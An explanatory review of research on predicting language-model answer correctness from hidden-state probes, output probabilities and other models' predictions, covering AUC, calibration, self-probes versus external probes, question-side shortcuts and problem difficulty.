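# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from what outside observers can read, in mathematics and factual questions

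## What an observer can read and how correctness is predicted

Correctness prediction is the task of estimating, without consulting an answer key, whether a language model has answered a question correctly or will do so. Suppose a model is asked which Lloyd Webber musical had its American premiere on 10 December 1993, and it replies *Sunset Boulevard*. It is also asked to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, and it replies x = 9. Both replies have the same even tone, and an outside observer wants to know which one to rely on. The observer can check the algebra by putting 9 into the equation, which gives 15 on the left and 23 on the right. The answer is therefore wrong, probably because the model forgot to multiply the 4 by 3. The observer can't check the answer about the musical by calculation and needs to know the fact.

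A model's internal activations often carry a usable estimate of whether its answer is right. The estimate may reflect something particular to the model, such as whether it retrieved the title, or features of the question that any competent reader would notice, such as whether it asks for an exact date, which is hard to remember, or the solution to a linear equation, which is easy to find. If it reflected only these general features, another model reading the same question would predict correctness just as well, and nobody would need to examine the activations of the model that answered. In this section, the target model is the one whose answers are in doubt, and the observer model is a different model that reads the same text.

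### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises them. The list at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the revision is an addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it in a form that simplifies to

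h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention step brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own and often supplies stored facts. Because every layer adds to a running total, something that an early layer computed can still be present many layers later.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, studied Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A question of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, one per token at each layer. Experimenters usually keep only those at the last token of the question, because a hidden state in these models can reflect only the text up to its own position, and only the last position comes after the whole question. Most studies try several layers, because layers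 near the input mostly track wording and the final layer is geared to choosing the next token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained the probes in *Masked by Consensus* in what is now the usual way. They asked each of three mid-sized open models up to ten thousand questions per dataset. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each model gave one fixed answer per question. A trivia answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted form of the true answer. For mathematics, the datasets' own scripts extracted the final result and checked that it was equivalent to the reference solution. With each grade, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, they stored the hidden state at the last question token from every fifth layer.

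Their main probe was a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to bring p close to 1 for questions the target got right and close to 0 for those it got wrong. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, while one of the mathematics sets had only about a thousand questions, so some weights will fit the training questions perfectly without predicting correctness on others. A penalty on large weights helps, but the main safeguard is to test on held-out questions. Ashuach and colleagues split the questions into ten parts, trained on nine, scored the tenth, and rotated until every question had been scored by a probe that had not trained on it.

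The probe learns to predict whatever the grader marked as correct, including the grader's mistakes. For example, a grader that only searches for "Paris" accepts the reply "not Paris but Lyon". The same hidden states can be used to predict different labels. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the method to computer programs, fitting one probe to predict whether the program works and another to predict whether the model's own verdict on the program is right.

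### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is a poor measure of these predictions. If the target is right nine times in ten, a rule that labels every answer correct is 90 per cent accurate but does nothing to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Most papers therefore report the AUC, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

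Suppose the probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except the one with 0.4 and 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83, although anyone who took the halved scores for probabilities would be badly misled. Calibration error is the average difference between the stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A predictor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a predictor on trivia questions alone and found that it ranked arithmetic questions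 very well, with an AUC of 0.93, even though its probabilities on unfamiliar kinds of task were mostly too low.

### What an outsider can get at

Outside observers differ in how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they see only its text. Grey-box access adds output probabilities, the numbers the model assigns to candidate tokens as it writes, and white-box access also includes hidden states. A black-box user can still, for example, ask the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, or have another model grade the answer. Papers define these terms differently. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of methods for detecting false or unsupported output, sorts detectors into only black-box and white-box, and counts those that use output probabilities as white-box. A result labeled "white-box" may therefore require only output probabilities, not hidden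 states.

An error can be "externally readable" in two senses. The target's own output may reveal it, for example through a low probability on the word "Sunset" or four different titles in five attempts. Or an observer model's hidden states, as that model processes the same text, may be enough to predict it. When the observer reads only the question, the target influences the prediction only through the training labels, because the researcher trains a probe on the observer's hidden states to predict the grades given to the target's answers. This is an external probe, whereas a self-probe uses the target's own hidden states. Belikova and Rykov, who call the observer an "inspector", point out that it replaces the target's internal signal with another model's, and they want researchers to report the substitution rather than treat it as equivalent to direct access.

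An observer can use output signals only if the provider returns probabilities or allows repeated queries. An external probe requires an open model to run and a batch of graded answers from the target model.

How much text the predictor reads also matters. Kadavath and colleagues use P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", for the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated from the question alone. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, estimated after reading it. When a target's answers vary between attempts, question-only prediction has limited accuracy because every answer to a question gets the same score. Kadavath and colleagues drew thirty answers to each question. If twenty are right and ten are wrong, a question-only score can't identify which ten are wrong.

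A predictor that reads the finished answer avoids this limit and has more public material to use, since anyone can substitute x = 9 into the equation. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) examined how additional text affects prediction, using a small model that solves number puzzles by writing out its search. Probes on the model's hidden states predicted eventual success better than chance early in the search, and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end. A question-only AUC of 0.75 in one paper and an answer-reading AUC of 0.9 in another are therefore results on different tasks, and the gap between them is little evidence of which method is better.

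### The public and the private part of a hidden state

Ashuach and colleagues express the issue as a decomposition. They posit that a hidden state combines two components:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part covers what any model processing the question can represent, such as its topic, the people and places it mentions and how difficult it looks. The private part covers states specific to one model, such as whether it succeeded in retrieving a fact. Where the private part helps to predict correctness, it is called privileged knowledge. In the example of the musical, the public part includes the fact that the question is about theatre and asks for an exact date. Whether this model has retrieved the title is private, if anything is. The formula is an assumption about what a hidden state contains. Nobody can separate the two parts and inspect them, so the evidence for the formula has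 to come from comparing probes.

The comparison trains a self-probe and several external probes on the same labels, the target's grades. If the private part contains nothing about correctness, every probe depends on the public signal, and the best-scoring probe should be the one on the model that represents the question most richly, whether or not that model is the target. If the self-probe beats all the external ones, the target's hidden states presumably contain information about correctness that the observers' hidden states lack. Experiments so far have found a small advantage of this kind for factual questions but not for mathematics.

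Neither outcome is conclusive by itself. "Private" only means that the information was not recovered from the observers tried. Ashuach and colleagues mainly used chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and an embedding model (one built to turn text into vectors for search and comparison) of similar size, and a stronger observer might recover more. A tie does not prove that a model has no private information, since an observer with a richer public representation can make up for lacking it. It is also unsettled how much different models should be expected to share. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that separately trained models converge on similar internal representations, but consider the support for its strong form fragile.

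Barez and colleagues use "privileged access" for a related idea, that a model has an advantage in explaining its own workings when someone elicits the explanation properly. Probing does not depend on this advantage, because the classifier takes the hidden state as input and the target model need not be able to report anything about itself.

### A signal can be decodable without being used

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe may pick up a correlation that plays no role in the model's predictions. For example, in one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74 per cent of the trials where the model had output the wrong one, while guessing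 would have succeeded in about 2 per cent.

Testing whether a model uses a signal requires changing its hidden state and observing the output. Nwadike and colleagues did this with their puzzle model, which has only 3 million parameters and plays a version of the Countdown numbers game, combining six given numbers to reach a target. They added the "correctness direction" to the model's activations while it worked, a technique called steering, but its play did not improve. In the best of their attention-head runs on 256 puzzles, steering corrected five wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Steering along the probe's own direction at all 22 attention heads corrected three answers and spoiled seven. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports no consistent gain from seven ways of choosing the direction, though the tests were small. The model might still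 use the information in a form that adding a vector does not reproduce. But a high AUC evidently does not guarantee a way to make answers more accurate.

The features a probe relies on can also partly overlap with those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many separate features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. Removing shared features flipped that output on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped it on about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped it on 1 per cent. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested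 on the other half, shared features still had a larger effect than probe-only features, but the gap narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) would restrict probes to generating hypotheses about what a network uses. But a correlation is enough for someone who only wants a warning about doubtful answers, provided it lasts. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection on these grounds and cite one that identified a planted hidden behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, though they list evaluating a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use. In correctness prediction, the danger is that the correlation may stop holding. A probe that has mostly learned that the target model does badly on questions about musicals will keep giving those answers low scores after an update has fixed the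 weakness.

### Early work, 2022–2023

Early studies used models far weaker than today's. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, estimated P(IK) by adding an output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and retraining the whole model, rather than just fitting a probe. After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.624 on grade-school mathematics. They already recognised that such a predictor might be measuring how hard a question is for anybody, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was therefore about six percentage points higher on the questions that it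 alone answered correctly. They also trained each model to predict the other's record. B predicted its own record better than A did (0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's record equally well (0.863).

Azaria and Mitchell left the model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its hidden states. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71 per cent for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B. The same classifier reached 54 per cent with representations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. A second test suggests that the larger models' hidden states are not indispensable. It used 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. Azaria and Mitchell tuned the best classifier's decision threshold on some of these sentences, and it reached 71 per cent accuracy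 on the rest. GPT-4 reached 84 per cent when asked to mark each sentence true or false from the text alone.

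## Predicting success from the question alone

A self-probe can predict whether a model will be correct before the model starts answering. There is no answer to check at that point, so any signal the probe finds comes from either the public or the private part of the hidden state, and it is hard to tell which.

### A correctness direction learned from trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two from Meta's Llama family, two from Mistral, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. They showed each model three sample questions with answers to fix the format, then asked the real question and stored the hidden state at the question's last token. The model then gave its most probable answer, which they graded.

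Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states of all the questions the model got right (μ_true) and of all those it got wrong (μ_false), and took the difference:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score measures how far a new hidden state lies from the midpoint, in the direction of the "correct" average. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, so it is slightly closer to the "correct" average. Its second number doesn't affect the score, because that number is the same in both averages.

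A probe this simple needs little data. The direction worked well when learned from 160 questions, and 2,560 gave results as good as the full 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned it from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia, then applied it unchanged to questions about which country a city is in, what year a well-known person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic gold medal. They also applied it to simple arithmetic such as 531 × 955 and to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

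They compared the direction with two black-box methods. One was to ask the target model how confident it was, from 0 to 100 per cent, that it could answer the question. The other was a classifier trained on the target's grades on trivia, with an embedding of the question from OpenAI's text-embedding model as its input. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the six models, with logistic regression as the classifier.

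| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

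On cities and birth years, the direction predicted success better than both alternatives for every model. It usually did better on medals and sums too, though the largest model's stated confidence was a better predictor on sums (0.91 against 0.84). On trivia, which the direction and the text classifier were both trained on, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues replaced logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the text classifier did better for all six, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90.

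### What the transfer to other subjects shows

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier learned quirks of the trivia questions, whereas the direction captured an internal signal of the model's competence that isn't available from the wording. The transfer results fit that account, but the two methods use different types of classifier as well as different input vectors. A difference of averages is a very rigid classifier, and rigid classifiers often transfer better because they are less able to fit the quirks of their training set. The text results show the same pattern, since XGBoost beat logistic regression on trivia but did worse on cities, birth years and medals for every model. A difference of averages computed from the text embeddings would have been a fairer comparison, and it might also have transferred better.

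The questions with extreme scores also suggest that the direction may track how famous a person is rather than the model's knowledge of itself. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring mistakes included A. A. Milne's birth year, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Any competent model that reads the question could represent these people's fame. Fame is relevant to both trivia and birth-year questions, so a direction that mostly tracked it would transfer between the two.

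Other results from the same experiments are mixed. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and the questions they answered this way had even lower scores than those they tried and got wrong. So the direction is related to how the target behaves, although obscure questions would also produce this pattern. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also learned separate directions from the smaller datasets, and most of these were nearly perpendicular to one another. They take this as a sign that some of the directions reflect features of a particular dataset that happen to go with correct answers.

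The direction failed on GSM8K but worked on simple sums, so numbers as such were not the obstacle. The GSM8K prompt also encouraged the models to solve multi-step problems in one go, because its sample answers contained only a final number, with no working. The models got between 11 and 44 per cent of the problems right. Choosing the layer to suit GSM8K raised the AUC only a little, to between 0.55 and 0.68.

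A yes-or-no classifier built from the direction had an accuracy of 0.50 on GSM8K problems after training on trivia, and 0.65 to 0.67 after training on GSM8K itself. These figures presumably give right and wrong answers equal weight, since always predicting failure would otherwise have been 89 per cent accurate for the weakest model. The hidden states therefore contained some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

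### Difficult for people, or difficult for this model

A probe that predicts success on mathematics problems might be tracking how hard they are for people or for the target model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difficulty on the same problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*.

For human difficulty they used ratings that Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, had estimated for about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics contests. The contests publish the percentage of entrants who solved each problem. Classical test theory uses that percentage directly as the measure of difficulty, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) explains. The drawback is that harder contests attract stronger students, so a problem that 30 per cent of entrants solved in one contest may be much harder than a problem with the same figure in another.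 Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the ability of the students from the difficulty of the problem. In the version that Ding and colleagues used, the chance that a student solves a problem is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and c is the chance of guessing the answer. On a question with five options, c might be 0.2. A student whose ability exactly matches the difficulty then has a 0.6 chance of success, and a student two units weaker has a chance of about 0.3. Fitting the formula to the contest results gives a value of b for each problem, which Ding and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A problem about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds scores 0.134. One that asks how many different integers can fit in a 16 × 16 table, if no row or column has more than four, scores 0.784.

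Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how difficult a problem was for a model by the model's success rate over repeated attempts. They sampled fifty answers per problem from two small Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort. They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, some to predict the human rating and others to predict the success rate, and tested them on 2,975 problems. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

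The probes predicted human difficulty well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at predicting the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.64 for both Qwen models and 0.40 to 0.58 for GPT-OSS. So a model's hidden state appears to be more useful for predicting teenagers' failures than the model's own.

The signal for human-rated difficulty is a clear example of a public signal. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models and found this signal across the range of models, with correlations as high as 0.88. It was stronger in larger models, as one would expect if it depended on how well a model understands the problem. Difficulty ratings based on the results of thousands of language models were harder to recover, with a best correlation of 0.58. But those ratings were for GSM8K and the human ones were for contest problems,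 so the gap may partly reflect the choice of problems, and the later comparison on identical problems is better evidence.

Models don't necessarily report this information when asked. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked GPT-4.1 to judge the difficulty of test questions. Its agreement with the levels based on real test-takers' answers was 0.578, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained for the task, reached 0.625.

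### How much the wording gives away

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried to predict difficulty without hidden states. The simplest method used only the problem's word count, which correlated at 0.15 with human difficulty and at 0.19 to 0.30 with the models' success rates. A better method used TF-IDF, which represents a text by the words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. Its predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty and at 0.25 to 0.47 with success rates. A list of words without their order therefore recovers most of what the probes recover about human difficulty, presumably because words such as "remainder" and "integers" are more common in harder problems.

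Probes also clearly beat word lists at predicting whether the most common of five answers would be right. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 on MATH, a benchmark of contest-style problems, and 0.78 on GSM8K. TF-IDF reached 0.76 and 0.57. The probe did much better on GSM8K than the trivia direction did, but the probe had trained on GSM8K and the model got 95 per cent of the problems right, so the two results are hardly comparable.

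Lugoloobi and colleagues call the signal for success "model-specific" and support this with two results. The signal predicts GPT-OSS's failures better than human ratings do, and the correlation between predicted model difficulty and human difficulty fell as the model reasoned for longer, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. These results show that the probe learned more than human difficulty, but not that the additional information is available only inside the target model. If a model is unusually weak at geometry, its failures will differ from those of students, but another model can also identify geometry questions. A probe on that other model, trained on the target's grades, could learn to predict the same failures.

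### Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS's success became harder to predict from the question as the model reasoned for longer. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Average AUC across three mathematics benchmarks also fell, from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64, while accuracy on MATH rose from 87 to 92 per cent.

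It makes sense that a snapshot from before the reasoning starts would become less useful as more of the work happens afterwards, but the fall in AUC was uneven. From low to high effort, AUC went from 0.85 to 0.86 on MATH, from 0.77 to 0.68 on GSM8K, and from 0.73 to 0.38 on the AIME 2025 contest. The AIME set has only 30 questions, and the model got 28 right at high effort, so that AUC depends on how the probe ranked two wrong answers. A different score for either could have changed it drastically. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

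The same two questions affect another finding. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal remains at high effort but in a more complicated form, because a small neural network had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. However, the neural network did better only on AIME, and it did worse on MATH and GSM8K.

The best evidence for a real decline comes from the 2,975 contest problems with human ratings, where AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.74 to 0.69. But the internal signal may not have weakened, because TF-IDF's correlation with the success rate also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, proportionally a larger drop than the probe's. With five attempts per problem, the success rate can take only six values, so if a model solves most of the problems, many will tie at the top and would be harder for any method to rank.

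GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find difficult, including ones it could solve reliably. The length therefore partly reflected how hard people find a problem, and someone who treated it as a sign of the model's own uncertainty would often be wrong.

### Subtracting what the question reveals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's success on factual questions comes from the question in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (first posted as *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*). They object that earlier researchers credited models with awareness of their own knowledge when the probes could have been exploiting patterns in the datasets.

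Subject matter is the most obvious of these patterns. Suppose the target gets 90 of 100 questions about cities right, but only 30 of 100 about Olympic medals. A probe that can only tell the two subjects apart, and gives every city question the same high score and every medal question the same low score, has an AUC of 0.81. That would be a respectable result in any of these papers, even though the probe has no information about whether the target knows a particular answer.

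The form of the question can also help predict success. On Mintaka, a set of trivia-style questions, Llama 3 8B got 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and 40 per cent of those with a numerical answer. Faulty answer keys can also make grades predictable. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can learn that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong, even when they are correct.

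Since nobody can list every such pattern, Seo and colleagues estimated their combined effect. They fed each question to Sentence-BERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its vectors to predict Llama's grades. A model that small should be able to recognise the subject and form of a question while knowing few of the answers. They call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect and subtract it from the score of a probe on Llama's own hidden states:

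model-side contribution ≈ AUC of the self-probe − AUC from the question alone

The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama follow. "New subjects" means the test questions covered subjects absent from the training questions. "Explain" is a set of requests for a longer description of a person, place or work.

| Test questions | Self-probe | Question alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
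| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.575 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 |
| The same, new subjects | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the most striking case, the self-probe gets an AUC of 0.888, but a tiny model that reads only the question gets 0.826. On new subjects both scores drop sharply, but the question-only score drops further, and the difference between them doubles. Seo and colleagues infer that the model-side signal declines less when the shortcuts disappear. On Explain, however, the difference shrinks by more than half on new subjects, so the pattern may not extend to long answers.

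They also tested the target's output probabilities, after instructing it to answer in one word. This measure did worse than the self-probe on the original ParaRel questions but better on new subjects, where its AUC was 0.731. A single confidence score can contain little information about a question's subject, which may be why changing the subject doesn't worsen its predictions.

The differences in the table can overstate or understate private information. Sentence-BERT is too small to encode the answers, but its size also limits what it can represent about the question. For example, it may not represent that Einstein is famous and a minor wrestler is not. The method overstates private information when it counts as model-side what a larger observer could have learned from the question but Sentence-BERT could not. It can also understate private information. If the target usually fails to retrieve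 facts about obscure people, then obscurity and failed retrieval carry overlapping information, and the method assigns the overlap to the question.

The choice of text model can even change the sign of the result. The same subtraction on the TriviaQA figures of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, with the OpenAI embeddings and XGBoost as the question-only method, gives a negative difference for all six models, from −0.03 to −0.11. Their difference-of-averages probe was deliberately simple, and a more flexible one on the same hidden states might have matched the question-only method. Still, the model-side contribution is 0.06 to 0.18 with one text model and below zero with another, so it can't be treated as a fixed amount of self-knowledge.

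### Why a successful self-probe is not enough

A self-probe with an AUC of 0.85 may have found a trace of whether the target retrieved the answer, or it may rely entirely on the target's detailed representation of the question's public features. Either could produce the same AUC. Scoring higher than TF-IDF or Sentence-BERT doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model with billions of parameters should capture more about a question than either baseline. Transfer to new datasets doesn't settle it either, since some public features, such as the subject's fame, matter in all of them.

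For some purposes, such as choosing which model should answer a question, it doesn't matter whether a probe relies entirely on public information. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each MATH problem to one of five models or effort settings, based on the predicted chance of success and the cost. They matched the 92 per cent accuracy of the most expensive setting for about 70 per cent less money.

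The distinction matters to someone who can't obtain the target's hidden states and wants to know what they are missing. They can't tell from a self-probe's score, however high, unless they compare it with the score of an external probe on a comparably capable observer.

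## Models that predict each other's correctness

To measure any advantage a model has in predicting its own correctness, researchers need to compare it with another model of similar ability. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same size. They trained each model to predict its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, including law and mathematics.

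### Swapping the predictors

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each predictor on about 10,000 graded questions and tested it on about 3,500 others. The target models answered in their own words, and a judge model graded their answers using the answer key. The predictor read the question, the target's name and, in one version, the target's full response. It had to reply "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was (or would be) correct, and its probability of "yes" served as the score.

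| Target | Predictor | AUC, question only | AUC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted correctness better than Llama in every comparison, even for Llama's own answers. Its lead was largest when it could see Llama's response, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the answers. A predictor that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia can mark "Sydney" wrong, whichever model wrote it. On MMLU, Qwen answered 83.5 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3 per cent.

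This may also be why Qwen judged Llama's responses better than its own. When Qwen gets a question wrong, it will often make the same mistake as a judge, but it can recognise many of Llama's. Size had a similar effect within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model judged its own responses with 69 per cent accuracy and the 27-billion-parameter model judged those same responses with 83 per cent.

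The question-only version is a better test of private information, because the predictor has no answer to check. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that, in this version, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 per cent accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. Llama was right about 78 per cent of the time, so calling every answer correct would have done about as well.

The AUCs are more informative, and they are compatible with models having a small advantage in predicting their own correctness. Qwen's AUC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when the target was Qwen and 0.006 higher when the target was Llama. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, these two leads should be about equal. The difference between them, 0.025, is the sum of the two models' advantages in predicting themselves, an average of about 0.012 per model. The same calculation gives an average of 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B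 and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Differences this small could be chance, but they are in the direction that private information would produce.

Fine-tuning might obscure information a model has about its own answers, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models predict their own and one another's correctness without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84, and its lowest AUC was for its own answers.

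### One predictor for many models

A predictor that is separate from its target model can learn from many targets at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared this general predictor with specific predictors, each a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the answers of one target. The general predictor had the same number of examples per target as the specific ones.

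| Target and test | AUC, specific | AUC, general | Calibration error, specific | Calibration error, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, MMLU | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.023 | 0.105 |

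In the second row, the specific predictor is Qwen3-8B trained to predict its own correctness, and it did worse than the same model trained on eight records. The general predictor was not trained on answers from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, or from Qwen3-32B, but it ranked their answers at least as well as predictors trained on those answers.

Other models' grades probably help because models tend to fail on the same questions. This overlap can also make an observer appear to have more information about a particular target than it has. Part of the gain came from longer training on the combined records. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the general predictor's lead in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

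In the last row, the general predictor had trained only on MMLU, while the specific one had trained on TriviaQA. They ranked answers equally well, but the general predictor's probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Xiao and colleagues corrected them by fitting a curve from predicted to actual success rates, using 5 per cent of the TriviaQA set, or roughly 700 graded answers. For example, if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 75 per cent of the time, the curve turns 0.9 into 0.75. The calibration error fell to 3.1 percentage points, while the AUC stayed at 0.896. A general predictor may therefore need a small number of graded answers from each new kind of question.

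### What the predictors rely on

Xiao and colleagues varied what the predictors could read about Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU. The general predictor had an AUC of 0.781 when it read only the question. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised this to 0.852, and adding the full response raised it to 0.890. The specific predictor scored lower in each case, with AUCs of 0.735, 0.810 and 0.857.

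Seeing the chosen option helps because the predictor can compare it with its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues attribute the further gain from seeing the full response to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But responses to mathematics questions often included over a thousand tokens of working, so the predictor may also have detected mistakes in the reasoning.

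The target's identity mattered much less. The general predictor that saw the question and chosen option had an AUC of 0.852 with the target's name and 0.847 without it, so most of what it had learned evidently applied to all the models.

These question-only predictors belong to an older line of research on assessors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an assessor as an external model that predicts a system's success on a task from features of the task. One of its assessors uses ratings of the task on 18 kinds of demand and on how hard the answer is to guess. Another is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that reads the task's text. *PredictaBoard* (2025) pairs 41 language models with twelve simple assessors, each a classifier on a vector representation of the question. None of these assessors has access to the target's activations, so their successful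 predictions rely only on public information.

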